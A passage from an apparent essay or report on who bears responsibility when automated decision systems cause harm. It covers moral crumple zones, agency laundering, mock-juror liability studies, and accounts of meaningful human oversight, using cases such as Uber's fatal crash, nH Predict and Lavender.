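Danaher (2022) later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some responsibility gaps are welcome. The paper is concerned with choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss, such as deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. People may deny that the choice is tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the psychological consequences. Each response has drawbacks, and Danaher thinks delegating to a machine could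 be a way of passing the choice on with fewer of them, provided people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible.

His two positions are compatible, but the first limits the second. A doctor gains little relief from handing the choice to a machine if the dead patient's family and the newspapers blame her anyway. The argument also applies only to tragic choices. The caseworker can often avoid harming either the claimant or the agency by making a telephone call, and in those cases her choice isn't tragic.

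### Vulnerability instead of control

Vallor and Vierkant think the whole debate has focused on the wrong conditions for responsibility. They call missing knowledge and control a "red herring", because people often lack both in ordinary life. Hunger, tiredness and unnoticed biases affect decisions, and the reasons people give afterwards are often invented, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. If imperfect knowledge and control were enough to rule out blame, hardly anybody would be to blame for anything.

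This shows that people can be blamed without having full knowledge and control, but not that knowledge and control are irrelevant. A tired caseworker can still open a file, whereas the nurse at the rural clinic can't read the image at all.

Vallor and Vierkant's positive proposal draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that holding people responsible is justified because blame and demands for an explanation help people become more responsible over time. Vallor and Vierkant argue that this works only if both sides are vulnerable to each other. The person who did the harm must be open to the victim's anger and able to feel guilt or lose standing. A machine isn't vulnerable in this way, and large organisations often shield the people who build and run it. The man who loses his rent money is vulnerable to everyone in the chain, but the developers have never heard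 of him and the director will never meet him.

Their *vulnerability gap* can therefore exist even when somebody is clearly to blame. It would exist in the case of the secret system if the director never had to face the claimants. But the director's position would be much the same if his staff used paper files, so it isn't obvious how much of the problem comes from AI. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further, arguing that the responsibility gap from AI reduces either to the question of whether a collective can be responsible or to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who is responsible. The invented agency is a good example of many hands, since the director, the developers and the caseworker each contributed to the stopped payment.

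## How responsibility divides among operators, organisations and developers

The problem of many hands is hardest when each person's part in a wrong is small and looks defensible. Suppose the developer of the benefits agency's system sets a low threshold by default because it expects caseworkers to weed out false alerts. The director gives each caseworker a long queue because he assumes the system has already removed the obviously honest claims. The caseworker stops payments without telephoning anyone because claimants can appeal. The appeals officer skims the file because a caseworker has already looked at it.

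Operators, organisations and developers each rely on a check that somebody else was supposed to make. If telephone calls cleared 90% of the 495 honest claimants with alerts, and appeals cleared 90% of the rest, about five would permanently lose their money. If nobody made either check, all 495 would lose it, and each person involved could blame a colleague for failing to prevent a result that nobody chose.

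In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as one of four barriers to accountability for computer systems. The others, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, are bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies owning software without being liable for it. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25 radiation machine. So many people were involved with it, from programmers to executives, that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done.

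Good records would help with that difficulty by showing who did what, but they help less if every contribution turns out to be minor. A minor contribution can still be culpable. Relying on someone else's check is defensible only while you have grounds to think they are making it. The director's plan depended on someone telephoning claimants, so he had reason to ask whether this was happening, and he could have learned in an afternoon that it wasn't.

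### From control to responsibility

People are to blame only for what they could have foreseen and changed, and the power to change things is spread along the chain. The developer controls the target, meaning what the system learns to predict, and the tests it must pass before release. The deployer controls the threshold, the workload, the incentives and the appeals. The operator controls the single case. A fault therefore belongs first to whoever could have put it right at reasonable cost:

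| Fault | Who could have put it right | Why the others were badly placed to |
|---|---|---|
| The system learned to predict "an investigator wrote this up as fraud" | The developer, with help from the deployer that kept the records | The caseworker sees only the score |
| Nobody tested the system on newly separated claimants | The developer, or a deployer that demanded the test | The caseworker sees too few such claims to notice the pattern |
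| Staff stop payments at a threshold suited to telephone calls | The deployer | The developer may not know what staff do after an alert |
| Caseworkers have four minutes for each file | The deployer | The caseworker can complain but can't hire anyone |
| A landlord confirmed the tenancy and the payment stopped anyway | The caseworker | Nobody else heard the landlord |
| An appeal takes ten weeks | The deployer | The caseworker's work ends before the appeal begins |

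The organisation that deploys the system is responsible for correcting half of the faults in the table, which is a reason to distrust any account of a failure that mentions only the software and the operator.

The argument from control has a loophole, because people can arrange to have less control. A developer could avoid testing its system so that it doesn't learn about the errors, and an agency could sign a contract that forbids it to change the threshold. Neither should escape blame that way. Responsibility depends on the control a party could reasonably have kept, and a party that gives up such control is responsible for that choice.

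One party may also notice a fault that only another can fix. For example, caseworkers may be the first to notice that residents of a new shelter all give the same telephone number, but only the developer can change how the system treats shared numbers. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that the quality of human oversight depends on relationships between people, including those between the professionals who use a system and the people who build it. If no one has the job of passing the caseworkers' observation to the developer, the deployer is at fault, because only the deployer deals with both.

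People can also disagree about who had control. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, show this with diagrams of cause and effect for an accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. A safety driver sat at the wheel, the software steered, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency brake because it interfered with the software. In one diagram the driver can always take over, and the car changes course if

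brake *or* software *or* driver

acts. In another, the driver influences the car only through the software. In a third, she has no influence at all, so she can't be accountable for the crash. Poechhacker and Kacianka don't say which diagram is right. Data can rule some models out, but usually more than one will fit what happened, so anyone who assigns blame should state which model they are using and let others challenge it.

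The choice of diagram can obscure who was involved. All three diagrams start on the night of the accident, with the brake already disabled and the driver in her seat. A diagram that started a year earlier would include the people who decided to test the car that way.

### Why the shares don't have to add up

The caseworker can deserve more blame without the director deserving less. Compensation, however, is a fixed sum, so a larger share for one party leaves less for the others to pay. If the agency owes a claimant £900 in arrears and damages, and a court makes the developer pay a third, the agency pays £600.

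The total blame for a failure isn't fixed, so blaming one party needn't reduce the blame on the others. In the diagram with an *or* between the three safeguards, any one of them would have been enough to change the car's course. Dividing the failure into thirds would suggest that each party had only a third of the power to prevent it, when each could have prevented it alone. Similarly, a killer is no less guilty because someone hired him, and an employee who sees a locked fire exit and says nothing is no less at fault because a second employee did the same. The total can also be close to zero, as when a careful agency makes an unlucky mistake.

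One person's conduct can still reduce another's blame. If a manager tells the caseworker that alerts are nearly always right, she is less to blame for not phoning, because he changed what she had reason to believe. Her blame would not be reduced if he had been just as reckless but had no influence on her.

The same point limits what the entropy measure of causal responsibility can show. If an operator's share is 8%, the remaining 92% measures how well the system's output predicts her actions. It doesn't measure blame left to assign to others, or how much anyone else could have done.

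When an agency establishes that its caseworker was careless, the agency may also have been careless. Inquiries that treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided tend to stop once they find a careless operator.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes an operator who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a collision to protect the driver. Elish deliberately reverses the comparison, because a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its reputation for being sound at the expense of the nearest person.

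Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes should have replaced the lost water, but someone had left their valves closed after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this.

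The operators had no direct reading of the water level. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. So they switched off the emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor "except for human failures". Yet managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down despite weeks of trouble with the pipe, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. Elish observes that "human error" in such reports generally means errors by operators, not by designers or managers.

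Her second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Pilots recover from such a stall by lowering the nose. But the nose had risen so steeply that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Each pilot also had a separate control stick, which didn't show what the other was doing. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

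American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish finds part of the explanation in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover itself fails, no certified part has malfunctioned, and the pilot is the only part of the system left that could have. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

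Her third case is the Uber crash. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety system would probably have stopped the car in time if it had been switched on. But viewers repeatedly saw video of the driver glancing down at her lap. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

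Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 gave patients overdoses, news reports blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. The operators also could tell that something was wrong only when patients felt pain. Elish expects crumple zones to form when an accident attracts publicity at once and the operator could see that something was wrong.

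Elish accepts that actions by the staff at Three Mile Island caused the accident and made it worse, and that the pilots had enough information to recover. The Uber driver may have been watching a television programme on her phone. An operator can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if people treat her fault as the whole explanation. Since blame has no fixed total, any carelessness by the driver doesn't excuse whoever decided that one person should watch a road where almost nothing happened for hours and react within seconds.

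The evidence for the concept consists of three accidents and the press coverage that followed, mostly American. Elish chose the accidents because they illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is, and she doesn't analyse who was legally liable. Her cases do show that blame can fall on the operator without anyone intending it, because headline writers look for a person to blame and certification rules define the machine as sound.

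### Agency laundering

Organisations sometimes use a system to obscure their own choices. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, by Rubel, Castro and Pham, describes this as agency laundering. It hides where a decision came from, much as money laundering hides where money came from. An agent launders its agency when it enlists a technology or process to take some action and lets that technology forestall demands that the agent account for bad results.

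The director of the invented agency might want to cut spending on housing support by a tenth. If he announced the cut, claimants and journalists would ask him to defend it. He could instead lower the threshold until enough payments stop, and tell anyone who complains that the system identified their claim as high risk. That may be true, but he would have chosen how many claims counted as high risk, for a reason that had nothing to do with fraud.

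Rubel and colleagues apply the idea of agency laundering to Facebook's automated suggestions for advertisers, Uber's app for managing drivers, algorithms that rate schoolteachers, and risk scores in criminal sentencing. They distinguish it from the responsibility gap because a director who launders agency meets all the conditions for blame and has made this hard to see.

A moral crumple zone shifts blame onto an operator, and it can form by accident. Agency laundering is a wrong that an organisation commits by drawing attention away from its own decision, often towards a machine that no one can punish. A director who tells complainants "the system flagged you" is laundering his agency. He is using the caseworker as a crumple zone if he says "the caseworker should have checked" after giving her four minutes per file. An organisation can do both in turn, first defending the score and then,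 once someone proves it wrong, asking why the caseworker trusted it.

An organisation can follow an automated system without using it to avoid responsibility. An agency does this when it publishes its threshold and its reasons, and answers questions about them.

### An insurer and its estimate of a patient's stay

Both ideas apply to nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurance group UnitedHealth, used it to manage care for older people whose Medicare benefits come through a private plan. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers assessed staff on how closely patients' stays matched the estimate. The target was reportedly to keep stays within 3% of the estimate, and later within 1%.

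The tool uses how long similar patients stayed in the past as a proxy for how long this patient needs to stay, so whatever made those earlier stays too short or too long also skews the estimate. The developer is responsible for this weakness, which is tolerable as long as the people who use the estimate are free to depart from it.

The reported target removes much of that freedom. On an estimate of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if staff had to meet the target only on average, letting one patient stay an extra week would mean cutting a week in total from other patients' stays. A case manager who knows that a woman lives alone and still can't climb her stairs has information the estimate may lack, but the target discourages the manager from using it. A manager who ignored it for that reason would share the blame with whoever set the target, like the caseworker who gave in to pressure.

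Patients could appeal, but few did, according to a lawsuit filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs, who include the families of two patients who died, allege that only about 0.2% of patients challenged their denials and that over 90% of the challenged denials were reversed. If both figures are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and about 180 reversals, and nobody would re-examine the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% isn't the tool's error rate, although critics sometimes call it that. But an insurer that loses nine in ten appeals has a strong reason to review the denials nobody contested.

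UnitedHealth replies that it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. It describes nH Predict as a guide that helps inform families and carers about the help a patient may need, says it bases coverage on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and considers the lawsuit meritless. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims and allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

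If the reply is true, the company's staff and doctors made the decisions, rather than the tool. It would then be harder to explain why managers measured staff against an estimate meant only as a guide. Calling this agency laundering would also require evidence that the company used the estimate to avoid answering for its own choice, and the reported target alone isn't enough to establish that.

### An alert at Kenwood High School

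On 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting outside Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after football practice. An AI system that scans the school's camera footage for guns raised an alert about him when he was holding an empty crisp packet. Police officers arrived with weapons drawn, handcuffed him and searched him.

By the school's account, the district's security staff reviewed the image before the police came, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal didn't realise they had cancelled it and reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support.

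The false alert was the least surprising part of the incident. Pupils so rarely hold guns that even an excellent detector will mostly raise false alerts, which is why the district had reviewers. They correctly judged this alert to be false. The failure came afterwards, when someone who had received the alert did not learn that it had been cancelled. Whoever designed the system for sending alerts, in the district or at the developer, could have made it send each cancellation to everyone who had received the alert.

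The principal could have telephoned the security staff. But if she believed there was a gun, she had only moments to decide, and calling the police by mistake must have seemed far less dangerous than failing to call if there was a gun. The officers had less to go on than anyone. A software alert with a picture attached had reached them as a report from a school, which sounds like something a person has seen. Each retelling left out some of the information about where the claim came from, much as the Kentucky detective's phrase "investigative tools" concealed a facial recognition match.

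Omnilert, which makes the system, expressed regret but said the process had worked as intended. The school superintendent also said the software had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. Both may be right about the separate parts. The certified autopilot in Elish's account also worked correctly until it handed over control. If every part worked and armed police still handcuffed a boy over a snack, the fault lies in how somebody chose to combine the parts.

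### Whom jurors blame

Malpractice cases involving AI are still rare, and most malpractice claims end in private settlements, so researchers ask mock jurors about invented cases. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who found no bleeding in a patient's brain scan, even though an AI system had correctly flagged the scan as abnormal. The patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

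The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. In the other, the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards, and 53% reached that conclusion.

Jurors may have had a good reason to distinguish the two. A radiologist who forms a view before seeing the AI's flag can compare the flag with an independent judgement, and reading a scan twice is more careful than reading it once. But the radiologist might not choose how often to read a scan. If the hospital decides that radiologists see the AI's result first and read each scan once, to save time, then in a good part of those additional verdicts jurors are punishing the radiologist for the hospital's decision. The participants were asked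 only about the radiologist, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have blamed the hospital.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports on an earlier experiment by the same team, using the same story. More than 1,300 participants judged radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, warns that this could leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI. According to Penn State, participants were also less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI, or if participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

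The error rate plausibly matters because a juror who hears only that "the AI caught it" may assume that its flags are nearly always right. If they are right as rarely as the invented agency's alerts, a radiologist who dismisses one will usually be correct, and the radiologist in this case made a mistake but was also unlucky.

Other researchers varied the treatment as well as the decision. In Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), some 2,000 American adults read about a physician who chose a dose of chemotherapy after an AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a much larger one. The physician accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with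 new participants in the United States and Germany, whom they recruited in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision:

| AI's advice and the physician's response | US public (Tobia and colleagues) | US public (Tacconelli and colleagues) | German public (Tacconelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
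| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Physicians who reject advice to give the standard dose depart from both the AI and ordinary practice, so their low ratings could reflect either. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the effect of agreeing with the AI. Whichever dose they gave, physicians who agreed with the AI were rated higher than those who did not, by 1.22 points in the American sample of 2020 and 0.42 points in the later American sample.

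The pattern recurred, and Tacconelli and colleagues present their results as a successful replication, but on these figures the advantage of agreeing with the AI shrank by about two thirds. Different recruitment may explain some of the drop, or Americans may have become less impressed by AI between the studies. Most of the averages are also well above the middle of the scale, so people generally thought the physicians' decisions were reasonable.

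German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so physicians' opinions matter more there than the public's. The 248 German physicians in the study were more lenient overall, but they too rated a colleague who accepted advice to give the standard dose above one who rejected it (6.03 compared with 5.31). They all came from academic hospitals, and few may ever have served as a court's expert. Neither study included a physician with no AI advice, so neither can show whether introducing such a system exposes a hospital's physicians to more blame.

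### Whom the public blames when a hospital uses AI

People can also hold the operator's organisation responsible. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked people how responsible a hospital was after a patient was harmed, and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action. The 299 participants in the first study, nearly all of them British, held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone (5.80), less when a physician and AI had worked together (5.10) and least when a physician had acted alone (4.67).

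The second study had 602 participants and compared three kinds of collaboration, labelled autonomous, sequential and interactive. Higher figures mean a stronger reaction against the hospital:

| Who provided the care | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
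| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician only | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

A physician's involvement reduced the blame on the hospital only if the physician worked interactively with the AI. Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, describes these physicians as actively reviewing, interpreting and validating the AI's recommendations. Blame under the other two arrangements didn't differ significantly from blame when the hospital used AI alone. The difference in legal action between interactive collaboration and AI alone might be due to chance (p = 0.068).

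These participants seem less satisfied by a nominal human presence than the people in earlier experiments, who held a nurse about equally responsible whether she approved each decision or merely could have intervened. However, Choi and colleagues asked a different question, measuring blame for the hospital and not for the physician. An interactive physician may have made people think better of the hospital's care, or may have given them someone else to blame. If the second explanation is right, hospitals could use physicians as a crumple zone to absorb blame that would otherwise fall on them.

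### What such verdicts encourage

Baird, a researcher on the *Nature Health* study, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because disagreeing and being wrong will count against them. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

Suppose that missing a bleed is 19 times as bad for patients as a needless further scan. By the formula for the action threshold, a radiologist who cares only about patients should order the scan if the probability of a bleed is above 1/20, or 5%. Now suppose an AI flag means that a miss would also bring a lawsuit, which the radiologist dreads as much as 20 needless scans. For the radiologist, a miss is now as bad as 39 needless scans, so the threshold falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. Patients whose risk is between 2.5% and 5% will then be scanned only because the radiologist fears a lawsuit.

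Fear of a lawsuit can also make radiologists less careful. If jurors are lenient towards a radiologist who agreed with the AI, then missing something the AI also missed carries less legal risk, and the radiologist has less reason to look hard at a scan the AI didn't flag. Both incentives push radiologists to agree with the AI, and if they always agree, they can't correct its mistakes.

The incentive to defer may sometimes benefit patients, when the system is more accurate. But jurors' reactions determine the size of the penalty for overriding it, so the penalty would match the system's accuracy only by coincidence. The finding about error rates therefore matters, because a jury that knows how often the flags are false can at least judge whether an override was sensible.

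None of these experiments shows who deserves blame. Tobia and colleagues point out that in every story in which the physician rejected the AI's advice, the advice turned out to be right. A physician who rejects bad advice harms nobody and isn't sued, so only the overrides that went wrong reach a court. If a radiologist dismisses a hundred flags, each with a 3% risk of a bleed, jurors will see only the three or so cases in which the radiologist missed a bleed, and not the roughly 97 in which the patient avoided a pointless scan.

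## What makes human control meaningful, in philosophy and in law

A jury can't judge a radiologist's override fairly without knowing what the radiologist was there to do, and lawmakers who require a person in the loop rarely say. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine roles that such a person might play. Here the caseworker at the invented agency plays each of them:

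| Role | What the caseworker is there for | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch scores that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the man's circumstances | Evidence of her own and the power to change the result |
| Resilience | To keep claims moving, or halt them, when the system fails | The skill to work without it |
| Justificatory | To give the claimant reasons | Insight into how the system reached its score |
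| Dignitary | To treat him as a person | Time to listen to him |
| Accountability | To answer for the decision | Power, information, judgement and time, if blaming her is to be fair |
| Stand-in | To show that the agency has done something about automation | Only to be there |
| Friction | To slow the process down | A step that nobody can skip |
| "Warm body" | To keep her job | Only to be there |
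| Interface | To enter the claimant's details and explain the result to him | A usable screen |

A design that helps people in one role can hinder them in another. According to Foxglove, DWP hides the risk score from caseworkers. This helps them correct errors but leaves them unable to tell a claimant why the system selected him.

The fire at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019 shows a worse conflict, in which a human check meant to weed out false alarms failed to produce a prompt response to a real one. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that French fire alarms don't alert the fire brigade automatically, because someone has to check first to avoid false call-outs. The employee who received the alert was on his third day in the job, and the message didn't specify where the fire was. He telephoned a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building.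 The employee then called his manager, who didn't answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alert and the call to the fire brigade.

People may also say a human is needed for one role when they want the human there for another. For example, professionals who want to protect their jobs can argue that they are needed to correct the system's errors. Crootof and colleagues point out that if errors are the real concern, lawmakers could require a more accurate system instead.

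### The MABA-MABA trap

Fitts's list is nicknamed "MABA-MABA", for "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Crootof and colleagues describe a *MABA-MABA trap*, in which lawmakers notice that algorithms are rigid and add a person for flexibility, expecting the strengths of both. They may get the weaknesses of both instead, since a slow person can delay a fast system and a biased person can make a consistent system inconsistent.

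Giving people more control can make a system less safe. In August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had found the new navigation system unreliable and switched it to manual mode. He didn't know that this removed several safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. A notice showed which station had control, but the type was so small that neither helmsman saw that the wrong one was steering. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

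Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the person is for, and then to regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together.

### Tracking and tracing

Even if we know what the caseworker is for, we still need to decide how much control is enough. Campaigners, diplomats and scholars faced that question over autonomous weapons. The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in that debate, according to *Meaningful human control* (2021). Many of them agreed that humans should keep control but disagreed about what would make it meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*.

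Tracking requires the system's behaviour to vary systematically with the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The "system" can include the people who work with the machine. At the invented agency, the relevant reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant is cheating, so whether the payment stops should depend on whether he is. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) traces this kind of test to the philosopher Robert Nozick. The test also resembles the sensitivity that Enoch and colleagues want from evidence. An agency that stops payments because of a postcode fails the test, because it would stop an honest claimant's payments just as readily. Phoning the landlord to check whether the claimant is cheating helps the agency pass.

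The result depends on which reasons count. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which are close to the action in time and narrow in content, from more distant *distal* ones. The caseworker's proximal reason may be to clear today's queue, while the agency's distal reason is to get housing money to people who qualify for it. A system that closes files quickly can meet the caseworker's goal but fail the agency's by leaving honest claimants without money for rent.

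*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also describes an argument that the reasons must be normative, meaning that they justify the action and don't merely motivate the person in charge. Otherwise, a director who lowered the threshold to cut spending would have meaningful control of the system, since it would be doing what he wanted.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and can bear moral responsibility for its results. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), if the operator isn't at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand their system properly. The nurse who approves cancer results she can't read doesn't meet this requirement, but a pathologist who tested the system and chose its threshold might.

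Neither condition requires a caseworker in the loop, and an agency could fail both even if a caseworker approved every decision. But the conditions are abstract. *Meaningful human control* acknowledged in 2021 that nobody had yet specified the general properties a designer would have to build into a system to meet them.

### Four conditions for the overseer

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, so they don't show whether a particular caseworker can do her part. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions for effective oversight, which Chiodo and colleagues describe as necessary and sufficient. The overseer needs:

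- *causal power*, the ability to change what happens;
- *epistemic access*, an adequate understanding of the system;
- *self-control*, the ability to act on her own judgement;
- *fitting intentions*, aims that match the purpose of the oversight.

An overseer can be able in principle to intervene but have no time to do so. The safety driver in Uber's test car could brake at any moment. But the car first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash, misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds, and warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, about the shortest time in which a person can react.

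Self-control can fail through tiredness as well as pressure. In April 2025 two men allegedly brought guns into the Melbourne Cricket Ground, past an AI scanner and the staff who searched the people it flagged. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired and may have stopped trusting a scanner that kept raising false alerts. A caseworker whose manager punishes overrides is under pressure instead, and may not dare to act even when she knows an alert is wrong. A caseworker who stops payments to people she dislikes has enough self-control but lacks fitting intentions.

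Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels, from least to most demanding. At the first, people take over when the system fails. At the second, they also detect its errors. At the third, people and the system together perform better than either alone. Results are a better test than the four conditions, but an agency can check the conditions in advance and can measure results only once the system is running.

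Gaube and colleagues also distinguish oversight of single outputs from oversight of patterns. Someone who examines a year of records can see that alerts about newly separated claimants are unusually unreliable, which even a caseworker who meets all four conditions can't tell from one file.

### Twenty seconds for each target

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published six intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war the army used its output to choose targets for air strikes. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. According to the officers, the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. It could mark someone who merely used a phone that had once belonged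 to a militant.

The Israeli army denied this. It said that it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that its information systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to check each target independently.

If their accounts are accurate, the officers had causal power, because they could refuse a target, but they had almost no epistemic access. Checking that the target was a man would catch only the errors in which the system had marked a woman. Their approval therefore contributed very little to tracking, because they would have approved a male civilian whom the system had misidentified by his telephone as readily as a fighter.

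Under tracing, however, commanders who knew and accepted the error rate could be responsible even though the officers exercised little control, because the commanders understood the system well enough to answer for the results. If the army's account is accurate, the analysts' checks might satisfy both tracking and the four conditions. To decide between the accounts, an investigator would need records of what the analysts examined, how long they took and how often they refused.

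### Counting the questions a machine puts to a person

Chiodo and colleagues try to define degrees of human involvement mathematically, using the *oracle machine* from the theory of computation. This is an idealised computer that can pause, ask an outside source, called an oracle, a question, and continue with the answer. In their definitions, the person in the loop is the oracle. A question is a *real query* only if different answers could lead to different results. The person can also stop the machine, but a stop doesn't count as a result.

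This gives three classes, which they illustrate with a route planner for drivers:

| Class | Real queries | Mathematical counterpart | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | Total function | It offers one route, which the driver takes or ignores |
| Endpoint action | One, whose answer is the final result | Many-one reduction | It offers several routes, and the driver picks one |
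| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly without limit | Turing reduction | The driver wants to visit a sibling; after several questions, it may suggest a train instead |

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where the stakes are high, because the same person can help solve more problems if the machine can consult her repeatedly. They recognise that people aren't ideal oracles. In computational terms, 20 yes-or-no questions are equivalent to a single choice among 2²⁰ (1,048,576) options, but nobody could choose sensibly from a list that long.

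Another problem is that the classes depend on what the person could do, not what she does. A caseworker who can choose among several actions but always presses "stop" still answers a real query, so her work counts as endpoint action. Yet Chiodo and colleagues treat a lender who looked only at a credit score as a case of trivial monitoring. That is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their definition. The entropy measure suits this purpose better because it uses people's actual choices.

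They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a system and attributing legal responsibility. The more often the machine prompts the person for input, the more she can steer it and the more of its intermediate steps she sees. But her answers and the machine's prompts influence each other, so it is harder to establish afterwards who caused an error than if she had made a single choice at the end.

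The difficulty is real, but "unavoidable" seems too strong. Chiodo and colleagues equate predicting a process with explaining it afterwards, but people can sometimes explain a process they couldn't predict. Nobody can predict a game of chess, yet a record of the moves often shows where a player went wrong. They reply that even a full log may not show how much the person's answers mattered, which is plausible for some long exchanges but not for all. The easiest person to identify is also not always the right one to blame. They class the Uber car as trivial monitoring, and the law held only the driver responsible in that case.

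Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British asbestos law when nobody can separate the causes of a harm. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), workers had developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Doctors couldn't tell whose fibres had caused it, so the House of Lords ruled that each employer had to pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Later that year, Parliament made each employer liable for the full damages in mesothelioma cases. The proportional rule would be harder to apply to a fraud score, because asbestos exposure can be measured in months, while there is no agreed measure of the risk that a developer, an agency and a caseworker each add.

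### Whether oversight rules protect people or systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green doubts that better definitions would be enough. He examined more than forty policies, which variously restrict decisions made solely by machine, emphasise human discretion or require meaningful human input. He argues that people can't do what these policies ask, because they defer too readily to algorithms, override them in biased ways, and have to supervise systems that agencies adopted to improve on human performance. He also argues that the policies make flawed systems seem legitimate and shield agencies and vendors from accountability.

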